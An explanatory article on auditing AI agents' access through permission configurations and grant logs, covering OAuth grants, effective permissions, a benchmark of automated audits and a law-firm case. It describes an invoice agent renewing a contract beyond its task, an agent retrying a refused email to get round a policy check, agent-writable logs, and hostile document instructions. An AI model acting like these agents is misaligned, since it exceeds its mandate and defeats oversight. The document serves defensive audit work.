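# Permission configurations and grant logs as evidence in access audits of AI agents

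## AI agents, their permissions and the purpose of an assessment

An AI agent consists of an AI model, which carries out tasks by calling software tools, and the program that runs the model. Agents search files, update customer records, send email and pay invoices through tools and accounts that someone has allowed them to use. The company that deploys an agent, its customers, its auditors and sometimes a regulator will want to know whether that access is properly limited. An assessor usually checks this by reading two kinds of record. The permission configuration contains the settings in force at a given time, which determine the tools, data and operations available to the agent. The grant log records, with dates, which permissions were requested and granted, and any later changes, expiries and withdrawals.

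How much either record can prove depends on how an agent comes by its permissions, and on what exactly the assessor wants to conclude.

### From model output to tool call

A language model on its own only produces output, mostly text. The program around it, called the harness, turns some of that output into action. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for corporate security teams, describes the harness as the software layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment.

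The two work in a loop, which Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, break into steps. The harness sends the model its context: the user's request, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the results of earlier calls. The model returns output that picks out a tool. The harness then makes the tool call, which is one request to run a named function with stated arguments, such as sending an email to a given address. The result goes back into the context and the loop starts again, until the model or the program's own logic ends it. A tool at the far end of a call may itself be another agent. (The text is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. A working group has since adopted it and continues it under another name, according to the IETF's status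 page, so its details may still change.)

Because the model proposes a call and the harness carries it out, passwords and keys can be kept out of the model's reach. Kasselman and colleagues require this, because a hostile instruction hidden in a document could otherwise lead the model to disclose them. A sentence in the agent's instructions, such as "never email anyone outside the firm", may well influence the model, but it is not a permission setting, because it does not block the call if the model proposes it anyway. The harness usually also writes the record of the run, which matters when an assessor decides how far to trust that record.

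### Where an agent's authority comes from

An agent may have its own account and obtain permissions in its own name, as an overnight batch job does. It may also act for a signed-in user who has delegated some of their rights to it. Under the scheme that Kasselman and colleagues describe, the service the agent calls must take the user's identity into account when deciding whether to allow access. The same agent with the same settings may therefore have access to more when acting for a senior partner than for a trainee.

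Stored keys are a cruder source of authority. An API key is a string that a service accepts as proof of a right to use it, and many programs keep one in a settings file for years. Kasselman and colleagues call static API keys an antipattern for agents because a key is not tied to any particular holder, conveys no identity, usually stays valid for a long time and is awkward to replace. The missing identity is probably the worst of these problems for an assessor, because if several programs share a key, the service's log cannot show which of them made a call.

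Leaving a tool off the harness's tool list closes one route to an action, but others may stay open. An agent whose harness runs on an employee's laptop and can execute shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) may be able to send email without an email tool if a mail password is stored on the disk. OpenAI warns that a harness does not by itself isolate the agent from its surroundings. The agent's effective permission is what counts, meaning what it can do once all settings, inherited rights and delegated rights combine.

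None of this settles what the agent *ought* to do with its access. Security engineers separate authentication, which establishes who is acting, from authorisation, which determines what that actor may do. A valid credential establishes only who is acting. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the research, draws a similar distinction between tool availability, which shows what an agent can invoke, and authorisation, which governs what it is allowed to do. It adds that permission at one boundary does not carry over to the next. For example, an agent with the right to read a document does not necessarily have the right to send it to anyone.

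An agent's permissions can allow an action that falls outside its task, as an example in OpenAI's guide shows. A company assigns an agent to process invoices. The agent detects that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor may be permitted and the amount under the limit, so every component allows the payment. But renewal means entering into a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. An employee would recognise a new commitment and ask, and conventional software would stop because the case falls outside its rules. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the job and go ahead. An assessor who checked only the vendor list and the payment limit would find nothing wrong.

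### Tokens, scopes and grants

Many of the records assessors read come from systems built on OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving one program limited access to another without sharing a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. The customer signs in to an authorisation server that the photo site trusts and approves the request. The server then issues the printing service an access token, a string that stands for a specific scope (say, reading photos but not deleting them) and a limited lifetime. The printing service presents the token to the photo site, which checks it and sends the photos. The customer can later withdraw this one permission without changing a password or cutting off other services. The server may also issue a refresh token, which the program can exchange for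 a new access token when the old one expires, so a reviewer who sees that access tokens last an hour cannot conclude that the permission also ends after an hour.

An AI agent takes the place of the printing service. Its token has a field that identifies the agent and, if the agent is acting for a person or another system, a field that identifies them. A log built from these tokens can therefore link an action to both.

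In Hardt's standard, an authorisation grant is a credential that a program exchanges for an access token. Writers on agents mostly use "grant" to mean the permission itself, as in "grant log". A person or system entitled to give that permission issues it with a scope and a period of validity. Zhou and Zhang distinguish a grant in this sense from an approval, which is an explicit confirmation by a user or reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or widens an existing grant.

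### Least privilege

Most people judge access by least privilege, the standard that a program should have only the permissions it needs for its work. Applying it to conventional software is tedious but feasible, because the program's calls are fixed in its code and a reader can list them. An agent, however, gets a goal and selects its operations while it runs, so the need for another file or a different tool may become clear only halfway through. As Zhou and Zhang put it, the plan is often incomplete when someone delegates the authority.

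A deeper difficulty is that "needs" depends on the plan. Zhou and Zhang imagine an assistant that has to write a report from approved records. It could process those records locally, or it could retrieve a broader dataset and send it to a hosted analysis service. Suppose both plans lead to an equally good report. The second plan may need every permission it uses, so an assessor who checks permissions against that plan will find no excess, even though the task never required them. Zhou and Zhang therefore want least privilege to apply to the choice of plan too. They write G for the permissions available under the current grant, A(π) for those that a plan π requires, and Π_q(g) for the plans that reach goal g at quality q or better. The agent should look for a plan π in Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G, meaning a good enough plan that requires only permissions the agent already has. If it finds none,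 it can ask for a wider grant, propose a more modest result or seek clarification.

It is not always clear which of two plans needs the smaller set of permissions. One may need sensitive local files, while the other may disclose data that is less sensitive to an outside company. Kasselman and colleagues recommend that agents request only the minimum scopes for a task, but their draft does not cover how to translate a task into permissions.

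The owner of an agent has to choose between a broad grant that covers unexpected needs and a narrow one that interrupts the work whenever such a need arises. Some systems defer part of this decision by checking each proposed call just before it runs. In either case, an assessor cannot work out from the agent alone what it should have been able to do, so the assessment depends on a written record of the intended permissions.

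### What an assessment is

Auditors have an established form for this kind of work, set out in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general international standard for assurance work other than audits and reviews of historical financial information. A practitioner measures a subject matter against criteria, or checks someone else's measurement of it. The practitioner gathers evidence and expresses a conclusion that other people can rely on. Before accepting the job, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable and that the necessary evidence is likely to be obtainable. In an access assessment, the subject matter is the agent's access or actions, and the criteria are normally the organisation's own policy.

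*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) applies this to statements that companies make about their agents. Under its definition, an auditable claim specifies the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes each record, and the rule for reaching a verdict from those records. "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these. A claim that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March met a numbered policy can be. The evidence may support an auditable claim, contradict it or leave it undecidable, which is the right verdict when the available records fit both compliance and violation. The paper adopts only the structure of an audit, leaving out sampling, materiality and the auditor's independence, so these verdicts are not professional opinions.

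The conclusion also depends on whether the assessor is judging the design of a control or its operation. A control here is any measure meant to keep the agent within bounds, such as a rule that a person must approve each external email. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a US standard for audits of financial reporting controls, treats the two separately. The auditor tests design by asking whether the control would achieve its objective if competent people with the necessary authority operated it as prescribed, and tests operation by asking whether it works as designed and whether the person performing it has that authority and competence. An approval rule may be well designed, but if the named approver left in January and a colleague has approved every request since, the settings would look the same as if the rule were working.

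An assessment's conclusion may apply to one date or to a period. Software buyers meet this distinction most often in SOC 2 reports, which are auditors' reports on a service company's controls over security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report is as of a specified date, and a Type 2 report covers a period, usually six to twelve months (Wolters Kluwer, 2022). The type also affects what the auditor must assess. In the parallel reports on outsourced services under international standards, a Type 1 auditor gives an opinion on the description of the controls and the suitability of their design, and a Type 2 auditor also gives an opinion on whether the controls operated effectively throughout the period, according to an IAASB staff overview (2009). A Type 2 report includes the auditor's tests and their results (*Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for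 Cybersecurity Examinations*, 2022).

In one such test, an example from the Cloud Security Alliance, the auditor samples employees who left during the period and confirms that the company properly revoked their access. For agents, the auditor would sample finished tasks and check that the permissions for each one ended when they should have. An auditor cannot do this from a single day's settings. A Type 2 report does not help either if the system it describes does not include the agent.

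### Records before, during and after a run

Zhao sorts the evidence by when it comes into existence. The declared configuration exists before a run, a log of the steps so far is available during it, and the record of the finished run follows afterwards. A configuration can show which actions were open to an agent, but a run record is needed to show which ones it took. Entries in the grant log can fall in all three periods, since an authorisation server may record a standing permission weeks before a run, an extra approval during it and a withdrawal the day after.

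The records also come from different systems. The harness typically writes the run log, the authorisation server writes the grant log, and a system that the agent's actions pass through, such as a mail gateway, may keep its own record.

### The document agent

Zhao works through a teaching case with invented records that is simple enough to use for the questions that follow. A law firm deploys a document agent that may read one matter folder (the file for a single case), summarise it and email documents. Its task involves one outside counsel, a lawyer at another firm. The agent obtains its permissions through OAuth, and the firm's authorisation server issues each grant as a signed token. Every email that leaves the firm must pass through a mail gateway, which logs the delivery and computes a hash of each attachment, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does.

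The firm tells people that "a person approves every external email", but its written policy, P-7, covers only external emails with an attachment. Each of these emails must fall within a grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash, and a signed-in person must have approved that grant before the email is sent. A lawyer can approve several documents for the same recipient in one grant. Grants that the agent obtains on its own behalf do not count. Three separate records are evidence of whether the agent followed P-7 in March 2026: the agent's own log, the authorisation server's grant log, which the firm's identity team exports, and the gateway's delivery log, which the IT department provides.

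## What a permission configuration shows

The configuration of the law firm's document agent lists the tools the agent may call. In Zhao's case, the list includes an email tool with no limit on the recipient's domain, and the settings require an approval step. An assessor can conclude that the agent may email any domain, although its task involves only one outside counsel. The assessor cannot determine from the settings whether every email in March met P-7, because the settings do not record emails.

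Even the conclusion about domains depends on reading the list correctly. The list contains what somebody wrote down, and the agent may be able to do more or less than that. It also doesn't show how much access the task requires.

### Declared, effective, used and needed permissions

Reviewers have to keep four sets of permissions apart:

- Declared permissions (D) are those that the configuration lists, or that a developer has stated the agent requires.
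- Effective permissions (E) are what the agent can in fact do.
- Used permissions (U) are those the agent has exercised during some observed period.
- Needed permissions (N) are those its task requires.

Excess privilege is E − N, meaning everything the agent can do that its task does not require. The reverse, N − E, is a shortfall, meaning everything the task requires that the agent cannot do, such as opening a folder it should summarise. People tend to notice a shortfall quickly because the work stops. Excess privilege produces no error message, so somebody has to look for it.

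The configuration gives D directly and E after some work. U comes from run records and service logs, and N from the written record of intended permissions.

Because N is hard to establish, reviewers often use U in its place. Microsoft's *Configure inheritable permissions for agent identity blueprints*, for example, advises administrators to check which inherited permissions their agents use and to remove the rest. This is sensible, but E − U can differ from E − N in both directions. The document agent might need to email a second lawyer only when the first is on leave, so a month's log could show that permission as unused. If the agent has been reading ten folders for a task that requires one, all ten count as used, and a clean-up based on use would keep its access to the nine it never needed. A longer log reduces the risk of removing a permission the agent needs, but the nine folders would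 still count as used. As Zhao, Li and colleagues put it in *CatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, "unused" in one observed run is only a proxy for "unneeded".

### How a reviewer works out effective permissions

A reviewer first confirms that the running agent loads the settings in the configuration. To support the common claim that the deployed agent is the documented one, Zhao requires the run record to identify the model, the tool definitions and the version of each control, and requires these to match what was in force. A configuration file from the developer's repository does not establish this match on its own.

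A permission configuration can also show whose identity an agent acts under. Microsoft distinguishes two kinds of access for programs that call Microsoft Graph, its interface to the data in its cloud services. With delegated access, the program acts for a signed-in user. With app-only access, it acts under its own identity with no user present. Some agents use both. In a security blog post on agent permissions, Microsoft reports that teams consistently fail to give a clear answer when asked which kind their agent uses.

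The reviewer then lists the rights of each identity the agent can use. An account may have roles, which are named bundles of permissions, and may belong to groups that also carry roles. Groups can contain other groups, so the reviewer has to trace every level of membership. Rights from all these sources normally combine, so an account with a narrow role can still have broad access through a single group.

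For delegated access, the reviewer has to do this for the user as well and compare the result with the scopes in the agent's token. The agent can do only what both allow, according to Microsoft's *Configure permission for an application*. For example, Microsoft's *Develop delegated permissions strategy* explains that an application with a scope for updating every profile in the company does not let everyone who runs it update other people's profiles. When an agent acts under its own identity, the user's rights no longer limit it, and its access depends on what administrators have granted to the agent itself.

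An agent's listed permissions can omit those it inherits. In Entra, Microsoft's identity service, a developer can define an agent identity blueprint, a template from which a company creates many agent identities. According to Microsoft's documentation of inheritable permissions, the developer declares which permissions the agents require and lists the applications whose permissions they may inherit. Neither step grants access. Access begins when an administrator consents, either for a single agent identity or for the blueprint. If the administrator consents for the blueprint and the application is on the inheritable list, all present and future agents created from the blueprint receive the permission. Entra merges the inherited and direct permissions when it issues a token. The inherited ones do not appear under the agent in the admin centre or in Microsoft Graph, the company's programming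 interface to its cloud services, so they are visible only in the token.

A reviewer who exports the developer's declaration may count permissions that no administrator granted. The declaration may also omit permissions that agents can inherit, because an administrator can consent to permissions the developer never declared. Exporting only the permissions assigned directly to the agent may miss everything it inherits. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) likewise describes API privileges spread over several objects, and adds that Microsoft blocks some permissions for agent identities altogether, including an application permission to read all chats. The safest course is probably to obtain a token issued to the running agent and read its scope and role fields. The result is reliable only for the day of the review, because under the "all allowed" setting agents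 also inherit permissions that an administrator adds to the blueprint later.

Many agents get additional tools from connected servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard interface between agents and tools. MCP leaves authorisation to the host application, the program in which the agent runs. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports that two coding agents, Claude Code in its default mode and Cursor, apply fairly fine-grained permissions to their built-in functions. When the same function comes through an MCP server, they offer only a choice for the whole tool, such as "Allow Once" or "Always Allow". A user who allows a GitHub tool so that the agent can review one public issue may give the agent access to every repository exposed through that tool. For each connected server, a reviewer needs the current list of tools and the rights of any credential the server uses to reach the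 system behind it.

A permission that requires approval stays in E, but using it depends on someone's consent. It helps to record separately which calls run freely, which wait for a person and which the harness blocks. One click on "Always Allow" lets a tool that needed approval for every call run without it. Claude Code also has an auto mode in which a model makes the approval decisions, which *Options, Not Clicks* describes as opaque and non-deterministic. In that mode, a reviewer cannot tell from the settings alone which calls would go through.

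Finally, the reviewer combines the agent's routes to data. A user's token allows only what both its scopes and the user's rights permit, but the agent needs only one working route. If the user's token does not reach a folder but a tool server's stored key does, the agent can read the folder. Permissions can also carry more risk in combination. Microsoft gives the example of an agent with access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each integration may look low-risk, but the agent may still be able to combine them to take actions that nobody authorised as a whole. The document agent can read files and send email, so it can send any file it can read to anyone.

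### An invented example with folders

An agent's excess access can depend heavily on the identity it uses. Suppose, extending the law-firm case, that the document agent needs one matter folder. The lawyer who uses the agent can open 40 folders, including that one. The firm has also created a service account for the agent (an account for a program rather than a person), which can open 500 folders, including the lawyer's 40. The agent's token has a scope for reading files that does not specify any folder.

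| How the agent acts | Folders it can open | Folders it needs | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lawyer's rights | 40 | 1 | 39 |
| With its own service account | 500 | 1 | 499 |
| Either way, with a token limited to the one folder | 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent can switch between the two identities, it can reach 500 folders, because it can use the access rights of both. A reviewer who checked only the lawyer's rights would miss 460 of them.

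The excess of 39 is specific to this lawyer. If a partner who can open 300 folders uses the same agent with the same settings, the excess becomes 299. A reviewer of a delegated agent should therefore ask who uses it, and calculate the excess for both a typical user and the user with the widest rights. With the service account, the excess is 499 for every user.

The two arrangements also differ in who gains access. When the agent acts with the lawyer's rights, a hostile instruction in a document can at worst expose folders the lawyer could already open. When it acts with the service account, the lawyer might ask it to summarise one of the 460 folders closed to them, perhaps because of a conflict of interest, and the agent will be able to comply unless another check stops the request. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, because someone with fewer rights can get it to misuse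 its own.

Delegated access is not always the better choice. An overnight job has no signed-in user to delegate access, and a firm can limit a service account to one folder, which would bring the excess to zero. In the example, nobody did so. The number of folders is also a rough measure, since one folder about an unannounced merger may matter more than 400 closed files.

### Tools without limits on their arguments

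Many systems can restrict which folders an agent can access, but restrictions on what the agent puts into a tool call are much less common. A configuration may allow the agent to send email without limiting the recipient, or to issue refunds without limiting the amount.

Token scopes contribute to this problem. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) explains that a scope covers an operator, such as making a transfer, whereas a user's task implies a complete operation, including the payee and the amount. There are too many combinations to list as scopes, and some values, such as the paper's example of "a quarter of my Citi balance", do not exist until the agent is running. Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that allows more detailed requests, does not solve this.

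Agent frameworks, the libraries developers use to build harnesses, have a similar gap in their default settings. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) examined specific versions of the public source code for LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. It looked for anything that compares a proposed call's argument values with a policy before the tool runs and blocks the call if they fail. Shah and Kathrotia (2026) report the result in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*. All three frameworks control which tools an agent can see, but none checks the argument values of each call by default.

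LangChain and LangGraph look up the tool by name, usually check that the input has the right form, and run the tool. Developers can attach callbacks, but a callback's return value does not reliably stop the call. They can also add a human approval step, which is off by default. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. The Stripe toolkit, which handles payments, has a fixed list of allowed actions and relies on the restrictions of the underlying API key. Within those limits, it forwards the amount, currency and customer as the model supplied them.

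Checking an input's format does not help much here, because an attacker's account number has the same format as a legitimate one. Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated this with a fixed model output that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain's normal process applied the change in a mock payment system, and a companion test reproduced the gap in LlamaIndex.

These findings concern defaults in public code. A developer may have added checks, and the audit did not cover what Stripe's remote server might do internally. Mellafe Zuvic also published a tool that supplies the missing check, which is a reason to read the results with some care. However, others can repeat the work because the audit examined fixed versions of the code.

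A tool list from one of these frameworks does not show that a tool's arguments are limited. A limit may exist in the tool's own code, in the service it calls, or in a check on each call before it runs, but the reviewer should treat the arguments as unrestricted until they find one. A rule in the agent's instructions is not enough. Shah and Kathrotia cite Yan's *When 'Do Not' Is Not Deny* (2026), which studied the rule files that coding agents load as instructions and found that between 84% and 96% of the security rules in them had no matching control in the harness.

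### How well automated audits find excess permissions

Doing all this by hand takes time, and a company with hundreds of agents will want software to do some of it. *CatchBench* tests how well such software works. Zhao and colleagues assembled 1,187 agent configurations from six sources and had each method flag the capabilities (listed tools or permissions) that the stated task or role did not need.

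Such a test requires an answer key, and the researchers made theirs in four ways. Three sources were real configurations: role files for CrewAI, an agent framework; workflow templates for n8n, an automation tool; and the tool lists of public MCP servers. Two models from different vendors labelled each capability in these configurations, and it counted as excess only if both labelled it unneeded. The fourth source was InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks on agents, where the user's tool counted as needed and the attacker's tools as excess. For SWE-agent, a coding agent, the researchers counted any capability that the agent did not use in a recorded run as excess. They wrote the synthetic configurations and added unnecessary capabilities to them.

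The scores use F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged capabilities that really are excess, and recall is the share of excess capabilities that the method flags. With P for precision and R for recall,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. A useless method can still score fairly well. In this collection, 2,893 of the 6,734 capabilities (43%) were excess, so a method that flags every capability has a recall of 1, a precision of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.601, which any serious method has to beat.

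| Source | Configurations | Share of capabilities that are excess | F1, flag everything | F1, rule scanner | F1, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrewAI | 298 | 24% | 0.388 | 0.448 | 0.518 |
| n8n | 219 | 8% | 0.154 | 0.411 | 0.362 |
| MCP servers | 144 | 49% | 0.654 | 0.644 | 0.744 |
| InjecAgent | 340 | 60% | 0.750 | 0.961 | 0.990 |
| SWE-agent | 130 | 40% | 0.574 | 0.570 | 0.467 |
| Synthetic | 56 | 62% | 0.763 | 0.842 | 0.972 |
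| All | 1,187 | 43% | 0.601 | 0.654 | 0.695 |

The rule scanner combined five keyword rules, such as one that compares the verbs in the task with the level of access, and scored 0.654 overall. The judge was the language model Llama-3.3-70B, which had no part in making the answer key. On the 1,182 configurations for which the judge gave a usable answer, it scored 0.695 and the scanner scored 0.648. The 95% interval for the judge's lead runs from 0.021 to 0.074, so the lead is probably real but small. Llama-3.3-70B dates from 2024, and a current model might do better.

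The published recall was 0.910 for the scanner and 0.839 for the judge, and their precision works out to about 0.51 and 0.59. For every 100 excess capabilities, flagging everything finds all 100 but wrongly flags about 133 needed ones. The scanner finds 91 and leaves about 87 false alarms for the reviewer to check, while the judge finds 84 and leaves just under 60. F1 favours the judge, but a security team might reasonably prefer the scanner if it would rather check 30 more false alarms than miss another seven excess permissions.

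The results for individual sources deserve more attention than the overall scores. On InjecAgent, Zhao and colleagues found that a rule which keeps the first capability on each list and flags all the others scored 1.000. It found all 510 excess capabilities with no false alarms, without reading any names or permissions, because the program that assembled the lists always put the user's tool first and the attacker's tools after it. The same rule scored 0.446 on CrewAI and 0.106 on n8n. A high score on InjecAgent is therefore weak evidence that a method can interpret permissions. The synthetic configurations have a similar weakness, because surface features that the scanners already read are enough to identify the added capabilities.

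No method did better than flagging everything on SWE-agent, and the judge did worse. This may be partly because the answer key recorded what the agent used in one run, while the judge had to decide what the task needed. If so, the low score partly measures the difference between use (U) and need (N). The MCP result depends heavily on one server that lists 622 capabilities. The best method beats flagging everything by 0.008 across all 144 servers, and by 0.104 when that server is excluded.

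That leaves CrewAI and n8n as the best evidence about the methods, but their labels are the least certain. The two labelling models agreed only moderately on these sources, with Cohen's kappa (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance) at 0.492 and 0.515. The judge scored higher than the scanner on CrewAI and lower on n8n. Preferences shared among language models could also favour a model judge wherever other models wrote the answer key. The effect is much larger when a model is scored against a key it helped to write. On the configurations they had in common, the two labelling models scored 0.824 and 0.955, against 0.703 for the judge.

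An automated review can also fail for reasons unrelated to judgement. In an earlier version of the test, the program that read the judge's answers required the name of each capability to match exactly. Five answers did not match, some because of a stray space, and the program recorded them as finding nothing wrong. One of the five concerned the server with 622 capabilities, 337 of them excess. The error reduced the judge's overall F1 from 0.695 to 0.659, about the same as the scanner's. In a company's own review, the same mistake would give its largest tool server a clean result regardless of what the judge had found.

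The *CatchBench* records have no fields for approval requirements or for the operations, scopes or allowlists that restrict a tool, so the methods compared declared permissions with needed ones. But excess privilege concerns effective permissions, and a scanner that reads only a tool list cannot detect an inherited role or a service account with access to 500 folders.

An automated permission review is a reasonable way to decide which agents a person should examine first, but a clean result is poor evidence that an agent's access is properly limited. A company that wants to rely on such a tool should test it on a sample of its own configurations that people have labelled, and compare its score with the score from flagging every configuration. It should also shuffle the order of the capabilities to see whether the results change, and count any configuration the tool could not process as unreviewed.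 Above all, the tool needs the agent's effective permissions and a written statement of the agent's task.

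## What a grant log shows

A reviewer can work out the document agent's effective permissions from its configuration, but not who granted them, when, or for what purpose. The grant log may record those decisions, and what a reviewer can learn from it depends mostly on which fields the authorisation server writes for each entry.

### The fields of a grant record

An assessor can answer most questions about a permission from nine fields in a grant log. Each missing field leaves a specific question unanswered, as the table shows for the law firm.

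| Field | What the assessor cannot answer without it |
|---|---|
| Agent | Which agent received the permission? If several share an account, the entry could belong to any of them. |
| Approver | Did an entitled person approve this, or did the agent obtain the permission on its own behalf? |
| Scope | Which operations, on which data, did the grant allow? |
| Arguments covered | Did the grant cover this recipient and this attachment, or just "sending email"? |
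| Reason | Which task was the permission for, and does the agent still need it? |
| Start | Did the permission exist before the agent acted, or did someone add it afterwards? |
| Expiry | Was the grant still valid when the agent acted? |
| Withdrawal | Did anyone cancel the grant early, and did the agent go on using it? |
| Policy version | Which rules applied on that day? |

Some of these fields need careful interpretation. The approver may not be the user the agent acts for. If an administrator consented once for every lawyer in the firm, an entry that names only the lawyer would wrongly suggest that the lawyer approved the grant. An empty withdrawal field may mean that nobody withdrew the grant or that the server failed to record a withdrawal. The reason is usually free text, which software cannot reliably match to anything, but it is the only field that connects a permission to the needed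 set N. A reviewer who finds access to 40 folders "for the disclosure exercise" can ask whether that exercise is over.

A missing field does more damage than a few missing entries, because it affects every entry. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) states this as a proposition about policies that software can check. If a field needed to decide such a policy is absent from every recorded step that could bear on it, the policy is undecidable from that log. P-7, for instance, depends on the attachment's hash. If none of the firm's systems recorded hashes, the firm could not show that any email complied, even with a million log entries.

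The log should also record refused requests. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that tries to send an email, is refused by a policy check, changes the content and gets a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log contains only the approval, the assessor cannot tell an ordinary email from a retry that got round the policy.

The IETF draft on agent authorisation by Kasselman and colleagues sets a minimum for audit records. Records must include the agent's authenticated identifier, the user or system it acts for (if any), the resource or tool, the action requested and the decision, a timestamp with an identifier that links related events, any risk assessment that influenced the decision, and any withdrawal with its cause. Of the nine fields above, the list omits the reason, expiry and policy version, although the draft requires policies to have versions. More seriously, as Zhao points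 out, it omits the arguments that determine the requested action's effect, such as an email's recipient. A firm could record everything on the list and still be unable to test P-7.

Kasselman and colleagues also repeat the standard advice that services should log a token's identifier or hash instead of the full token. This limits what leaks if someone steals the log. But the service's log then identifies a grant without describing it, so the assessor depends on the authorisation server having kept the details.

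### A grant and a click in the chat window

Many harnesses pause before a sensitive call and ask the user to confirm it. When the user clicks "Yes", the harness records the click and the call goes ahead. Under Kasselman and colleagues' draft, the agent must not treat that click alone as sufficient authorisation. The confirmation must be tied to a verifiable grant from the authorisation server. The working group's successor to the draft, *AI Identity Management System*, keeps this wording, which Zhao quotes.

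The draft describes how to turn the click into a grant. When the agent reaches a step that needs more authority, it requests it from the authorisation server. The server contacts the user through a separate channel, for example by sending a push notification to an authenticator app on their phone. The user approves or refuses there, and the server makes the final decision. An OpenID protocol called Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) specifies this exchange.

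The difference matters to an assessor because, in the chat window, the agent's own harness displays the question, receives the answer and writes the log entry. A fault in the harness, or an agent with write access to the log, could produce the same entry without anyone clicking. A grant entry, by contrast, comes from a system outside the agent, after a person has signed in to that system.

Even a genuine grant does not always involve a person. An agent acting for itself can get a token by proving its identity to the authorisation server, without any user's approval, and the log still records a valid grant. Under P-7, only grants approved by a signed-in person qualify, so an assessor who merely counted grants could pass emails that no person had seen.

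Existing standards do not make this rule easy for firms to follow. Kasselman and colleagues acknowledge that CIBA fits poorly when an agent needs confirmation mid-task. IDPro's *Assembly Required*, an article for identity professionals about the draft, lists this among the gaps that need new work and notes that the gap has already prompted another draft. Work on binding an approval to exact arguments is also unfinished. The draft describes transaction tokens, which a service can use internally to tie a request to details such as a payment amount, so that nobody can reuse the token with a different amount. Zhao proposes that a future standard tie each human approval to its arguments in a similar way.

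A firm can write a policy that accepts clicks in the chat window. An assessor could then check whether the log contains a click for each email, but the only evidence that the clicks happened would come from the agent's side.

### From a statement to a claim that records can settle

The law firm states publicly that "a person approves every external email". This is not an auditable claim in Zhao's sense because it doesn't specify the policy version, the period, the records or who keeps them. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent to an external address between 1 and 31 March 2026 met version 3 of P-7.

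For each of these emails, the assessor has to find an approved grant that names the recipient and the attachment's hash and was valid when the agent sent the email. The assessor must also be able to obtain the records, in this case the firm's three logs.

The rewritten claim is narrower than what the firm tells people because it leaves out emails without attachments, whose text can disclose as much as a file. A reader who saw only the verdict might assume it applied to the original statement, so the assessor should publish the rewritten claim with the verdict.

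The assessor and the firm then agree on how the records will lead to a verdict, before anyone opens them. Under Zhao's rule, the verdict is

- *contradicted* if the required records establish that the agent took an action covered by the claim and that the action violated the policy. Where the violation consists of something missing, such as a grant, the log that should contain it must be complete for the relevant period;
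- *supported* if there is evidence that the records captured every action covered by the claim, and each of those actions conforms;
- *undecidable* in every other case, and the assessor names the record that is missing.

### The March emails

Zhao considers the claim under five states of the evidence, labelled A to E. In state A, the only evidence is the configuration, which records no emails, so the claim cannot be decided.

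In state B the assessor has all three logs and looks at one email, tx-19, sent on 4 March. The agent's log lists grant g-5531 for this email. The authorisation server's log records at 10:02:11 that the user Alvarez approved that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash. The mail gateway delivered the email at 10:02:15, and the hash it computed independently matches. The token's signature verifies, and the token was valid when the agent sent the email. This email met P-7, but the claim about March still has no verdict because it covers every other email as well.

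State C concerns tx-23, an email the agent sent to press@example.net on 6 March. The agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat interface, under Alvarez's account, but names no grant. The gateway delivered the email with a matching hash, but the authorisation server's log contains no grant that covers it. The email violated P-7, and this one violation is enough to contradict the claim for the whole of March.

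This verdict holds only if the server's log is complete for the whole period in which a grant could have been issued. If the server issues grants that stay valid for 60 days, an approval from January could cover an email in early March, so a complete log for March alone would not be enough. The verdict establishes only that the approval P-7 requires did not exist, and Alvarez may well have read the email and wanted to send it.

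In state D, the agent's log entry for tx-31 names no grant and lacks the identifier that would link it to entries elsewhere. The firm lost the authorisation server's log for that hour in a storage migration. As with tx-23, no surviving record shows a grant. But the lost log may have contained a proper approval, and the surviving records would look the same either way, so whether the email was authorised is undecidable. Zhao considers it an error to treat the gap as a violation and wants the lost log reported as a separate record-keeping failure.

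This rule could reward a firm for losing inconvenient logs. Reporting the loss separately helps, and a firm could also adopt a second policy of keeping the grant log for, say, two years. The lost hour would then contradict a claim about record-keeping, even though the claim about emails would remain unresolved.

In State E, the gateway recorded four external emails with attachments from the agent's account, but the agent's log contains only three. The log passes its cryptographic checks, which protect existing entries but cannot reveal one that the agent never wrote. As with tx-23, the server has no grant for the fourth email, but here people may also use the account. The claim covers only emails that the agent sent, and the gateway's entry does not establish who sent this one. The claim therefore stays undecidable until another record identifies the sender, such as a gateway field for the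 program that connected.

Contradicting a claim of this form takes far less evidence than supporting it. Suppose the gateway had logged 200 deliveries in March. To support the claim, an assessor would have to match all 200 to grants and have good reason to believe that the agent could not bypass the gateway to send email. If 199 matched and one record was lost, the assessor could neither support nor contradict the claim. One email like tx-23 would be enough to contradict it. An assessor with limited time should therefore probably look first for deliveries without a grant.

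Zhao has not tested this method on real records. The paper proposes planting known violations in a complete set of records, deleting some fields and logs, and counting how often assessors reach the wrong verdict. Until someone runs this test, nobody knows how often real assessors would mistake state D for state C.

### What an approval proves about judgement

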